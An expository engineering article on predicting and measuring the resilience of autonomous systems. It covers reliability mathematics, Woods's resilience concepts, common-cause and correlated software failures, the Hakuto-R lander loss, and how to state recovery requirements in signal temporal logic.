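# Predicting and Measuring the Resilience of Autonomous Systems

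## What resilience means and how it differs from reliability

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses, decides and acts towards a goal without a person directing each step. It is resilient if it keeps its essential functions, or regains them soon enough, when its surroundings change, including in ways nobody foresaw. Reliability is an older and much better-defined engineering term for dependability, and much confusion comes from treating a reliability figure as evidence of resilience.

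Three examples show the range of autonomous systems. A driverless taxi uses cameras and other sensors to carry passengers through city traffic. An underwater vehicle follows a pipe or cable along the seabed to inspect it. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop that Marie Farrell and three colleagues organised, describes one that uses the low-cost BlueROV platform. It has to cope with currents, limited communication and no satellite positioning, and it relies on sonar because it cannot see clearly. A software agent has no body. Someone might ask it to rebook forty travellers after an airline cancels a flight, and it would work through booking sites, a calendar and a payment service until it finished or got stuck.

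### Faults, failures and the conditions around them

A fault is a defect inside a system, and a failure is the event in which the system stops doing what it should. A fault can exist for years without causing a failure. A worn seal on the underwater vehicle is a fault; if water gets past it, reaches the battery and ends the inspection, that is a failure.

A disturbance is any change, inside or outside the system, that can push its performance below normal. *Grand Challenges in Resilience* (2019), a research agenda for autonomous systems, sorts them into natural failures of hardware or software, deliberate attacks, and unexpected inputs from the physical world or from people. For the software agent, these might be a crashed server, malicious instructions planted in a web page, and a booking form that the airline redesigned overnight.

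The operating environment is everything outside the system that affects its performance, including weather, terrain, other agents, networks, and human helpers. The operational design domain is narrower. It is the makers' statement of the conditions in which they intend the system to work. A taxi company might list city streets, speeds below 60 km/h, day or night, and rain but no snow. The actual conditions can still fall outside that list, for example if snow starts ten minutes into a trip.

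### Reliability

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its function for a stated time under stated conditions. In *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026) write it as R(t) = Pr(t_f > t), the probability that the time of failure, t_f, is later than t.

To get a number out of this, one has to assume something about when failures happen. The simplest assumption is a constant failure rate, λ (lambda). In any short stretch of time Δt, a part that still works has a chance of about λΔt of failing, whatever its age. The probability of survival then shrinks by the same proportion every hour, which gives

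R(t) = exp(−λt)

Suppose a thruster on the underwater vehicle fails on average once in 2,000 hours, so λ = 0.0005 per hour. For a 100-hour survey, λt = 0.05 and R = exp(−0.05), or about 0.951. The thruster will fail in roughly one survey in twenty. For 2,000 hours, R = exp(−1), or about 0.37, so a part with an average life of 2,000 hours has only a 37% chance of lasting that long.

The constant failure rate is a simplification. Failure rates often start high because of manufacturing defects, level off, and then climb again as parts wear out, a pattern engineers call the bathtub curve. The formula suits the flat middle of the curve, where a thruster that has run for 1,900 hours is as likely to survive the next 100 as a new one.

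The phrase "stated conditions" is the bigger restriction. The definition fixes the conditions in advance, and λ describes the thruster in the water where its failures were counted. Suppose that water was clear. In a silty estuary the failure rate might be ten times higher, which would lower the reliability for the same 100-hour survey to exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. Or silt might make hardly any difference. The figure of 0.951 is still correct for clear water, but more testing in clear water will only make it more precise.

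In *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), an interview in the software-engineering magazine Increment, the systems engineer David Woods called reliability "a record from the past" that rests on the assumption that the future will be just like it. This is a little unfair to reliability engineers, who use R(t) as a forecast and know that it is conditional. But they usually estimate the failure rate λ in that forecast from past failure counts, so the forecast holds as long as the conditions under which they counted those failures persist.

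### Woods's four meanings of resilience

Woods helped to found resilience engineering, the study of how systems and organisations cope with surprise, in the early 2000s after several accidents at NASA. About a decade later, when the word "resilience" had become common, Woods (2015) sorted its technical uses into four groups in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering*. Rebound is the return to normal after a disruption, and robustness is the ability to keep performing under a defined set of disturbances. Woods is interested in the other two. Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch when a surprise pushes the system past its usual limits, and sustained adaptability is the ability to keep adapting to new surprises as conditions change over the long run.

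Graceful extensibility, the least familiar of these, is the opposite of brittleness. Every system has finite resources, so it can handle only a certain range of conditions, which Woods calls its envelope. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, he describes brittleness as a rapid fall-off or collapse of performance once events push a system past the boundary of its envelope. This boundary shifts, and people tend to be overconfident about where it lies; Woods holds that systems are generally more brittle than those responsible for them realise. A system with graceful extensibility keeps working beyond the boundary by changing how it operates. His recurring example is a hospital emergency room that, after a mass-casualty event, brings in staff from elsewhere, spreads into extra space and draws on the rest of the hospital.

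Graceful extensibility differs from graceful degradation, which is a gradual and bounded loss of performance as stress rises. Extensibility concerns what a system can bring in to avoid losing more performance. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) traces Woods's term to a blend of "graceful degradation" and "software extensibility", the practice of designing programs with future additions in mind.

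### One taxi in a snowstorm

Eisenberg's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts* applies the four concepts to a power grid. Composite poles that survive storms give it robustness, backup generators give it extensibility, repair crews give it rebound, and microgrids (small local networks) give it adaptability. The concepts also apply to a vehicle. In a hypothetical case, a driverless taxi with one passenger is halfway up a hill when heavy snow begins.

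The taxi's designers expected some snow. Heated sensor covers, winter tyres and training on snowy footage let it continue at a lower speed, and the passenger barely notices. This is robustness, and it lasts up to about the severity the designers planned for.

Then snow packs over a sensor faster than the heater can melt it. The taxi pulls over and waits. After eight minutes the heater has cleared the sensor and the trip resumes. This is rebound, and the natural questions are how long the stop lasted and whether the taxi regained its full ability.

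Further up, ploughs have left banks of snow that narrow the road to a single lane, and the lane markings have vanished. The taxi's design doesn't cover these conditions. A brittle taxi, which drove flawlessly until then, stops in the one open lane and blocks an ambulance. A taxi with some graceful extensibility follows the tracks of a bus, gets a remote operator's help in choosing a place to wait, and gives up on reaching the address to keep its passenger warm and out of the traffic. By the usual measure, that trip fails because the passenger has not arrived, but the taxi has still performed its essential function of keeping the passenger safe.

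Sustained adaptability would be visible over several winters rather than in one storm. The company might change its sensors, its staffing and its arrangements with the city's plough crews, and keep enough spare capacity to change them again when the next problem is flooding. This is a property of the fleet and the company more than of the taxi.

Improving one of the four can also weaken another. Eisenberg points out that a composite pole is tougher than a wooden one but costs more and is harder to replace quickly. Similarly, a sealed, heated sensor could withstand more snow but take a day in the workshop to repair when it breaks.

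### The disagreement over the word

Researchers disagree about which of these abilities count as resilience. *Beyond Robustness* (2021), a survey of multi-robot systems, uses "resilience" only for withstanding or overcoming adverse conditions and unknown, unmodelled disturbances, and distinguishes it from robustness. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026) counts robustness as one of the four parts of resilience, along with adaptability, survivability and recoverability. The 2023 glossary classifies graceful extensibility under adaptive capacity, whereas Woods treats it as a separate view of resilience. Use of the term has also grown, from about 150 engineering papers with "resilience" or "resilient" among their keywords in 2000 to over 2,200 in 2021, according to *Beyond Robustness*.

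Definitions of resilience differ partly in wording, but researchers also disagree about what kind of thing resilience is. Some treat it as an observable, measurable recovery after a disruption, while resilience-engineering researchers treat it as a capacity to act when surprised, which a system has or lacks before anything goes wrong.

Paglioni and colleagues offer a clear specimen of the recovery approach. They wrote with infrastructure in mind, but their formula carries over to a vehicle on a mission:

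ρ = (1 − q) × (1 − t_res / (t_mission − t_fail))

Here t_fail is the time of the failure, t_res is how long the recovery takes, and t_mission is the planned length of the mission. The shortfall in reliability after the recovery, compared with a new system, is q. Suppose the underwater vehicle breaks down at hour 40 of a 100-hour survey, takes 6 hours to recover, and then has a reliability of 0.9, so q = 0.1. Then ρ = 0.9 × (1 − 6/60) = 0.81. An instant and complete recovery scores 1, and a vehicle that does not recover before the survey ends scores 0.

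This measure is useful because its times come straight from a log, although the reliability after recovery is an estimate and harder to get. An engineer can also put two vehicles through the same breakdown and compare their scores. Different recoveries can get the same score, since a complete recovery that takes 11.4 hours also scores 0.81, but the full resilience curve, which plots the service level over time, shows the difference. A more serious limit, which Paglioni and colleagues acknowledge, is that there is no score until something has failed, so a taxi that drives through the storm without stopping gets no ρ. The 0.81 also describes only one breakdown, and it is evidence about the next one only to the extent that the two are alike.

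Resilience-engineering researchers hold that resilience begins before a disruption. Hollnagel (2009), in *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering*, defines a resilient system as one that can adjust its functioning "prior to, during, or following changes and disturbances" so that it continues to perform as required. Woods, in *Resilience is a Verb*, describes adaptive capacity as a readiness, present before any disruption, to recognise that the plan no longer fits and to change it. NASA's mission controllers constantly rehearsed anomalies to practise working as a team when surprised, though they fully expected that the next real anomaly would match none of their rehearsals.

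Woods argues that any system covers a limited range of conditions because resources are finite, and that the gaps in its coverage move because the world keeps changing. Some surprises are merely rare, such as a flood larger than the records led anyone to expect. Others are what he calls model surprise, where the event exposes a mismatch between the world and the model on which people built and ran the system. Testing recovery from a longer list of disturbances helps with rare events but does little about model surprise. It may even hurt, because features that make a feedback system robust to some disturbances necessarily leave it fragile to others, a result that *Aligning Different Schools of Thought on Resilience of Complex Systems and Networks* (Yu, Rao and colleagues, 2018) takes from control theory.

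This argument shows that no list is complete, but lists may still be informative. A taxi that has coped with fifty very different disturbances may well cope better with a new one than a taxi that has met only three, but we need evidence to know whether it does.

Resilience engineering also has trouble with evidence because, as Yu and colleagues observe, adaptive capacity is harder to monitor than performance. Most of what researchers know about it comes from case studies of hospitals, armies, space missions and web companies. These studies are rich in detail, but the researchers usually know the outcome, so it is tempting to credit the systems that survived with adaptive capacity and deny it to those that collapsed. Woods proposes monitoring how close a system is to saturation, the point where current demands have used up its ability to respond to further ones. This could give advance warning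 of trouble, but not the probability that the taxi gets through next winter's worst storm.

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) tries to measure Woods's concepts, using 400 simulated household tasks and ten methods of controlling a robot. Two of the methods, Reflexion and CoPAL, had similar success rates (56.3% and 55.8%), but the extra work they needed to recover from disruptions differed by a factor of 4.8. Success rates alone would not have shown this difference, which supports the view of resilience as recovery. To measure graceful extensibility, the researchers raised the severity of a stress step by step and looked for the robot's stress capacity, the greatest severity at which it still met its minimum requirement. This measure is useful, but the researchers chose the stresses, so it is closer to graceful degradation than to what Woods means. They did not measure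 sustained adaptability because they considered it harder to observe directly in a robot's runs.

One way to settle disagreement over the definition of resilience is to use two terms. Yu and colleagues separate specified resilience, "of what to what", from general resilience to disturbances of every kind, expected or not. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) draws a similar distinction for self-driving vehicles, between events inside the design basis (the threats and events the designers planned for) and events beyond it, and calls resilience to the latter "a more formidable challenge". Recovery measurements can support a claim of specified resilience, but a claim of general resilience also needs an argument about capacity, which nobody has a settled way to quantify.

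Researchers also differ on how far a machine can be resilient without human help. Woods regards catching unforeseen breakdowns as a fundamentally human skill. Yu and colleagues argue that engineered systems do not reorganise themselves after a collapse, and that the people who depend on them do the repairs. On this view, a driverless taxi is resilient only together with its remote operators and mechanics, and testing the taxi alone measures only its robustness. *Beyond Robustness* is more hopeful about machines and describes robots that could reorganise as a group and draw on one another's abilities. Woods and Yu's group wrote before agents built on large language models came into wide use, so their view of what machines cannot do may be out of date. Even so, a report that a system "recovered" is hard to interpret without knowing how many people helped.

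## Why reliable components do not guarantee a resilient system

Whole vehicles seldom fail often enough for engineers to measure their reliability directly, so engineers usually estimate it from the parts. They measure how often thrusters, batteries and computers fail, then combine the figures to calculate the probability that the whole vehicle will fail. Aircraft and nuclear engineers have relied on this method for decades, but it depends on several assumptions that a change in the operating environment can make false, even if every component figure is still correct.

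### Combining component figures

Components are in series when the system needs all of them. Their reliabilities multiply:

R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

In the underwater vehicle's 100-hour survey, using invented figures, the thruster's reliability is 0.951, as before, and the sonar, battery and computer have reliabilities of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995. The vehicle's probability of completing the survey is 0.951 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995, or about 0.918, which is lower than the reliability of any single component.

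Components are in parallel when any one of them is enough. The group then fails only if every member fails:

R = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)…(1 − Rₙ)

If the vehicle carries a second thruster and can finish the job on either one, the probability that both fail is 0.049², or 0.0024, so the pair has a reliability of 0.9976. This raises the reliability of the whole vehicle to 0.963 and cuts the chance of a failed survey from 8.2% to 3.7%.

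A fault tree can model a system that combines series and parallel components. The analyst puts an unwanted event at the top, such as "the vehicle loses propulsion", and works down through its causes to basic events with known probabilities. Logic gates connect the levels. The event above an OR gate occurs if any event below it does, the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do, and the event above a voting gate occurs if at least a set number of them do. Here the vehicle loses propulsion if the battery fails or both thrusters fail, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99 × 0.9976, or about 0.0124. The tree can also guide spending. The battery accounts for about four-fifths of that probability, so adding a third thruster would hardly help.

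The figure of 0.0124 is credible only if the two thrusters fail independently, 0.049 holds in the water where the vehicle will dive, the order and timing of events make no difference, and the tree contains every cause that matters. Stamatelatos and Vesely (2002) warn in NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that a tree covers only the faults its analyst judged realistic. This tree, for example, leaves out the possibility of a fishing net wrapping around both thrusters.

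### Two sensors in a storm

The net is an example of a common-cause failure, in which one condition makes several parts fail at once. Even ordinary weather can invalidate the assumption that parts fail independently.

Suppose a driverless taxi has two identical sensors and can drive safely on either. (These numbers are invented too.) In normal weather, which prevails on 99% of trips, each sensor fails with probability 0.0001. On the other 1% of trips there is a storm, and each sensor fails with probability 0.1. An engineer who pools all the trips finds an average failure probability of

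0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0011

and, assuming independence, squares it to get a joint failure probability of about 1.2 in a million. But both sensors are always in the same weather. The correct calculation squares first, within each kind of weather, and averages afterwards:

0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.1² ≈ 0.0001

That is 100 in a million, some 83 times higher, and storms account for almost all of it.

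The two sensors have no physical link, and they fail independently of each other both in storms and in normal weather. Their failures are dependent only when the engineer pools the two kinds of trip. If one sensor fails, there is a 91% chance that the taxi is in a storm, so the chance that the other has also failed rises from 0.0011 to about 0.09.

Adding sensors makes the estimate less accurate. With three sensors, the pooled estimate of the probability that all three fail is about 1.3 in a billion, but the true probability is 10 in a million, over 7,000 times higher. The third sensor reduces the probability of total failure by a factor of ten, while the engineer expected a factor of about 900.

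If storms rise from 1% of trips to 3%, the joint failure probability triples to 300 in a million, even though no component has changed and a bench test of either sensor would give the same results as before. Only the operational profile has changed, meaning how often different conditions occur in use. An engineer who raises each sensor's average failure probability to 0.0031 and squares it again still gets only 9.6 in a million. The same reasoning applies to a fleet, since one event can stop many vehicles together, as a blackout in San Francisco did to driverless taxis.

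### Programs that fail together

Copies of a program share all its bugs, so running it on a second computer gives no protection against them. N-version programming, which dates from 1978, is meant to provide that protection. Several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting one another, all the versions run at once, and a voter selects the majority answer. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

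Whether they do fail independently depends on something like the weather. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave the mathematics. They imagine the whole population of programs that programmers might write to a specification, and let θ(x) be the proportion of those programs that fail on input x. An easy input has a θ near zero and a hard one has a high θ. The average of θ, weighted by how often each input occurs in use, is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails. Two randomly chosen programs both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

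P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E denotes the average and Var the variance, a measure of how much θ differs from input to input. The squared average is the answer that independence would give, and the variance is the amount by which that answer is too low. It vanishes only if every input (bar a set that practically never occurs) is equally hard. The taxi sensors obey the same formula, with weather in place of inputs. The squared average is 1.2 in a million and the variance supplies the other 98.8.

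Failures can therefore be very rare and still strongly dependent. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical case in which about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the rest causes at most a tenth of programs to fail. A single program fails on average twice in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, voting among five versions would cut that rate by more than five orders of magnitude, but because the programs tend to fail on the same inputs, it falls by only about two. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen versions, rather than the five that would be enough under independence. If some inputs instead cause more than half of all programs to fail, a larger vote is more likely to be wrong on those inputs, and adding versions can eventually raise the overall failure rate.

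These results are averages over the population of possible programs. Two particular versions might fail on entirely different inputs, and would then fail together less often than if their failures were independent. The theory therefore allows for useful diversity, but it gives no reason to expect independent failures just because the programmers worked separately.

Eckhardt and Lee had to invent their distributions of θ because they lacked data. Knight and Leveson provided some in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks fifteen geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. An earlier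 experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson could correct them beforehand. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed faults that the programs had in common. All 27 programs then ran on a million random inputs, and the experimenters compared their outputs with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

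Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and even the worst was right on 99%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs, a figure derived from the study's test statistic. The excess was 100 standard deviations, too large to be due to chance.

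Some programmers made the same mistakes. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but fails in borderline cases because computers have limited precision. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and the common failures involved programs from both universities. The students also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, which is roughly what we would expect if θ varies.

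Knight and Leveson cautioned against generalizing from their experiment, which covered one application and used short programs (327 to 1,004 lines), written mostly by people with little professional experience. However, the most experienced real-time programmer among them also made several of the common mistakes. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if versions failed independently, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method replied that a stricter development process could bring failures closer to independence. The correlation of faults was still "a debatable topic" almost twenty years later, according to Cai, Lyu and Vouk in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

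Whether separately written versions of a program fail independently has recently become a practical question again. Cost was the main obstacle to writing multiple versions. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software-engineering blog, language models have lowered it enough for people to experiment with many versions of one specification. If a single model writes them all, they may share the same misreadings of the specification, and someone would have to repeat the 1986 experiment to find out how much.

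### When the system responds

The discussion so far has treated components as either working or failing, with no response from the system. An autonomous system detects problems and responds to them, and Gorman and Payne (2019) argue in *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment* that this calls for a different kind of analysis. They work at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and focus on unmanned ships.

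The argument in *Predicting and Measuring the Resilience of Autonomous Systems* starts from control theory. An open-loop system, such as a washing machine on a timer, follows a set procedure and cannot respond to disturbances. Its reliability is the chance that the procedure works under the initial conditions and a prescribed range of disturbances, which a fault tree can capture. A closed-loop system compares what it observes with its goal and corrects itself. Its reliability is the chance that it stays near the goal or returns to it, which depends on how disturbance and response unfold over time. Every autonomous system must be closed-loop because no person is there to intervene, even at the highest level of control.

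In ordinary risk analysis, analysts score the probability of each hazard separately from the severity of its consequences, then combine the two scores to decide which hazards to deal with first. Gorman and Payne say that fault tree analysis relies on this separation, and that the separation generally fails for an autonomous system.

Their list of operating conditions for a ship includes a fouled propeller. Suppose an unmanned ship's propeller stops one nautical mile from a rocky shore and the ship drifts towards it at two knots, reaching it in thirty minutes. If clearing the propeller takes twenty minutes, the ship must detect the problem within ten to escape with a short delay instead of being wrecked. Twenty miles out, the same fouling would cause only a delay, even if the ship took longer to detect it. The severity of fouling therefore depends on the ship's position, the wind and how quickly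 the ship responds, so a table can't give it a single value. Wind may well also affect the chance of fouling and the chance of detecting it.

An analyst could add "ship notices too late" to a fault tree as a basic event, but one probability would not cover all the situations the ship might be in. Ten minutes is ample at sea but barely enough near the rocks, so the analyst needs a different probability for each combination of wind, distance and earlier failures. With enough of these, the tree becomes a clumsy simulation. Gorman and Payne's argument is conceptual and does not compare a static and a dynamic estimate for the same ship, so the size of the static estimate's error is unknown. It is probably small for a system whose responses are few and quick. Gorman and Payne also accept that the traditional methods handle redundancy well.

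### The loss of Hakuto-R

A system's response to a problem can itself cause harm. On 26 April 2023, Japan time, the Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander, part of the Hakuto-R programme, during an automatic descent. It published its findings a month later in *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023).

The lander began its descent from about 100 km above the surface. It measured its altitude with onboard sensors and also kept an estimate of what the altitude should be. On the way to the landing site it crossed the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high, and the measured altitude rose sharply as the ground fell away. According to Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, the laser rangefinder registered this change correctly.

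The software, however, contained a filter that rejected any measurement too far from the estimate. The designers had added this filter to keep the lander stable if a sensor broke and produced wild readings. The jump in measured altitude at the cliff exceeded the filter's limit, so the software classed the sensor as faulty, ignored its altitude data from then on, and relied on the estimate alone. When the estimated altitude reached zero, the lander was upright and descending at less than one metre per second, as planned, but it was still about 5 km above the surface. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel, and ispace believes it then fell.

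According to ispace, the sensor measured correctly and the lander completed its planned deceleration. A fault tree built only from component failures, such as "rangefinder fails" and "engine fails", would therefore not have shown how the lander was lost. It was lost because a response meant for a bad sensor was triggered by a different disturbance that the lander could not distinguish from one.

The filter was reasonable given the assumptions behind it. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor fault causes a large jump on one descent in 1,000, while terrain causes one on only one descent in 100,000 when the route crosses gentle ground. A large jump is then a sensor fault about 99 times out of 100, and the software should reject it. If the route changes to cross a 3 km cliff, every descent includes a real jump. The filter is now almost always wrong when it rejects a jump, even though the filter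 and the sensor have not changed.

ispace says a major contributing factor was its decision to change the landing site after the critical design review (the formal check of the finished design) in February 2021. The change affected the plan for verifying the software, and the many landing simulations that engineers ran did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. In Woods's terms, the filter made the lander more robust to sensor faults but brittle in terrain its designers had not prepared it for.

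The company's second lander crashed in June 2025, also after trouble with altitude measurement, but ispace (2025) traced this loss to the laser rangefinder itself, which delivered valid measurements too late for the lander to slow down enough. The company ruled out the landing software and judged it likely that the rangefinder had deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected. SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) reports that officials said at the press conference that the software fixes from the first mission had worked. Better component reliability figures might have warned of the second loss, but they would not have helped with the first, which happened because the software rejected the rangefinder's measurements.

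### How far reliability analysis can stretch

Reliability engineers have long known about shared causes of failure and reacting systems, and they have tools for both that go beyond the plain fault tree.

For shared causes the simplest tool is the beta factor. The analyst assumes that a fraction β of each unit's failures come from causes that disable all the redundant units together, while the rest strike units separately. If each of two units fails with probability q, then

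P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

For the taxi's sensors, q is 0.0011, and a β of 0.09 gives the correct chance of losing two sensors, about 100 in a million. The same β is still fairly accurate if storms rise to 3% of trips and the analyst updates q to 0.0031: the formula gives about 287 in a million, and the true figure is 300. But if storms become more severe, so that each sensor fails in 30% of them instead of 10%, β rises to about 0.29 and the old value no longer fits. A single β also treats every shared cause as disabling every sensor, so it puts the chance of losing three sensors at 99 in a million, when the true figure is 10.

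Risk analysts for American nuclear plants mostly use a finer model, the alpha-factor model or a relative of it, according to Ma's *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*. The alpha factors are the shares of failure events that disable exactly one unit, exactly two, and so on. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, by Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, discusses a newer version that also includes the causes of the failures, which is a step towards modelling outside conditions such as a storm as well as components such as sensors.

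Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* describes how researchers estimate these factors for nuclear plants by searching reports of equipment failures. The 2020 update used the most recent fifteen years of data. A new driverless taxi lacks the long failure history of power station pumps and valves, and its software may change several times a year, so its β is closer to a guess.

Dynamic fault trees account for the order and timing of failures. Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues (2019) built them for self-driving cars in cooperation with BMW, in *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees*. Dynamic trees add gates that static trees lack. A spare gate represents a backup that fails less often, or not at all, while it is idle. A priority-AND gate fires only if its inputs fail in a certain order. Order matters for a switch between a main and a fallback computer,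 because the fallback can't take over if the switch breaks before the main computer does, while a switch that breaks after the changeover does no harm. Software turns the tree into a map of all the states the car can be in, with a rate for each transition, and calculates the chance of reaching a failed state.

The extra detail shows up in the results. Ghadhab and colleagues compared, among other designs, a full driving computer backed by a simpler safety path that runs all the time, and a main computer with a fallback that stays idle until needed. Over 10,000 hours both had about a 1% chance of failing outright. But the chance of having lost full functionality was 5.2% for the first and 1.6% for the second. Anyone interested in graceful degradation would want to know that, and the researchers point out that static trees cannot supply most measures of this kind. (They chose the failure rates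 for illustration, so the percentages describe no real car.)

Gorman and Payne mention a further step, dynamic probabilistic risk analysis, in which analysts model the physical process. For example, they could simulate the fouled propeller thousands of times, with random winds, positions and delays in noticing the problem, and count the wrecks. The same runs give both probability and severity, so analysts don't have to separate them. Nuclear engineers used early versions for reactors, and others have since applied the approach to unmanned aircraft.

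With these methods, an analyst who knows the storms, the response times and the ways parts fail together can account for all of them. But the calculation covers only the events and conditions the analyst includes, and the analyst has to find their probabilities. For example, Ghadhab and colleagues assume that functions such as environment perception, which builds the car's picture of its surroundings, contain no systematic faults, meaning design flaws rather than hardware breakdowns. This assumption is sensible for comparing hardware layouts, but it excludes the kind of fault that destroyed Hakuto-R.

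An analyst could easily have added "filter rejects a true reading" to a fault tree for that lander. But to assign the event a probability, the analyst would have had to examine the terrain along the new route, and anyone who did that would have seen the cliff and changed the filter.

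## Setting the requirement and choosing a measure

Before a fault tree can give the probability of an unwanted event, or a simulation of a drifting ship can count wrecks, someone has to decide which outcomes are unwanted. A resilience requirement takes five decisions: which function the system must preserve, what quantity represents that function, how low the quantity may fall, how long it may stay there, and which disturbances the requirement covers. These decisions should come before the choice of measure. A program can compute dozens of measures from a log, but without a requirement nobody can tell whether the results are good enough.

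### From a function to a requirement

Most systems do several things, and only some of them are essential. The taxi in the snowstorm kept its passenger safe but didn't reach the address, so whether it succeeded depends on whether the company had named safety or arrival as essential. In *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent*, Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021) explain that deciding what is essential is hard for computer systems under attack, because their parts depend on one another in complex ways that can change over time, and because they have to protect their data as well as stay available. A software agent that keeps rebooking travellers while leaking their passport numbers has preserved only part of its function.

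The service level is the measured quantity that represents the function. For the underwater vehicle, it might be the metres of pipe inspected per hour. A convenient quantity can represent the function poorly. In a military simulation described by Ligo and colleagues, one cyber-attack cut the system's performance by 50% but had little effect on the mission measures, which included counts of plans developed and flights flown. They take this as a sign that the system absorbed the attack well. It could also mean that the mission never needed more than half the capacity. Either way, under a requirement based on technical performance, the attack would have counted as a serious failure even though it hardly affected the mission.

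Even two measures of the same service, such as met and unmet demand, can give different pictures of a disruption, as Helfrich, Ciolacu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A General Multicriteria Optimization Perspective on Resilience*. Suppose a taxi fleet completes 100 trips an hour, and a rail strike raises requests from 100 to 200 an hour. Completed trips stay at 100, so that measure doesn't change, but unmet requests rise from zero to 100 an hour.

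The lowest acceptable level of performance and the longest acceptable outage should be based on the consequences of falling short, not on what the system can achieve. An inspection vehicle can often stop for half an hour without harm because the survey schedule has some slack, but a taxi stopped in a live traffic lane has much less time.

The list of disturbances needs severities as well as names, and it should make clear whether the system has to cope with several at once. Engineers can also work in the opposite direction, by fixing the requirement and calculating how bad a disturbance the system can take. Das, Monir and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems*, define resilience this way, as the largest disturbance a system can tolerate from a given starting state while still meeting its specification. Their method calculates a lower bound on that disturbance.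 The starting state matters because a vehicle with a full battery can fight a current that would defeat the same vehicle at the end of its survey. (With several kinds of disturbance, the tolerable combinations fill a volume, which belongs with the tests that map it.)

With invented numbers, a complete requirement for the underwater vehicle might be that it must inspect at least 240 metres of pipe an hour, which is 60% of its normal rate. If the rate falls below that, the vehicle must regain it within 30 minutes and keep it for at least two hours. It must do all this in currents of up to one metre per second, in visibility down to two metres, and after the loss of one thruster, but it need not do so under all three conditions at once.

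### Stating recovery in temporal logic

When that requirement is stated in ordinary English, people can still disagree about whether a vehicle meets it. Suppose the vehicle falls below its minimum rate at 10:00, recovers at 10:05, fails again at 10:15, and recovers for the rest of the day at 10:25. The wording doesn't settle whether it recovered within 30 minutes.

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for statements about how measured quantities behave over time. A program can check such a statement against a log, so two people with the same log must get the same answer. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use it to define resilience. Let φ (phi) be the condition to preserve, here "at least 240 metres an hour". Let α be the time allowed for recovery and β the time the recovery must last. Their formula is

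R(φ) = ¬φ U[0, α] G[0, β) φ

The symbol ¬ means "not", U means "until" and G means "always". The formula is true if φ stays false until some moment within α and then stays true for at least β. If φ is true at the start, the recovery time is zero and only the duration matters.

Simpler formulas can accept or reject the wrong behaviour. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should stay in its lane. The car violates "always in lane" if it departs briefly, even if a neighbouring vehicle crowded it out. It satisfies "eventually in lane" even if it returns for a moment and drifts out again. Engineers often use a stability formula, "within α, the car returns to its lane and stays there for β". This works better, but it still accepts the underwater vehicle's behaviour that morning, because the recovery at 10:25 came within 30 minutes and lasted. Chen and colleagues' formula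 rejects that behaviour because it counts only the first recovery, which lasted ten minutes. It also gives each violation a single recovery time and a single duration, so engineers don't have to choose which episode to score.

The score is a pair of numbers that give how much earlier than α the system recovered and how much longer than β the recovery lasted. With limits of 30 and 120 minutes, a vehicle that recovers after 20 minutes and holds its rate for 160 minutes scores (10, 40). One that recovers after 5 minutes and holds its rate for 125 minutes scores (25, 5). Both pass, and neither is better in both respects, so Chen and colleagues keep both pairs instead of combining them. But they always rank a pair that meets both limits above one that misses either, so (1, 1) ranks above (−2, 3) despite the shorter duration.

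Formal wording removes ambiguity, but engineers still have to choose the right condition. Chen and colleagues simulated a delivery drone that had to stay at least 1.5 metres from buildings and allowed it four seconds to recover. The drone's load made it spiral as it climbed, and it came too close several times. When they applied the formula to each breach, the worst one ended 0.25 seconds late. When they kept the same flight and time limits but made "keep the distance for the whole flight" the condition to recover, the drone was 73.3 seconds late, because that condition became true only after the last breach.

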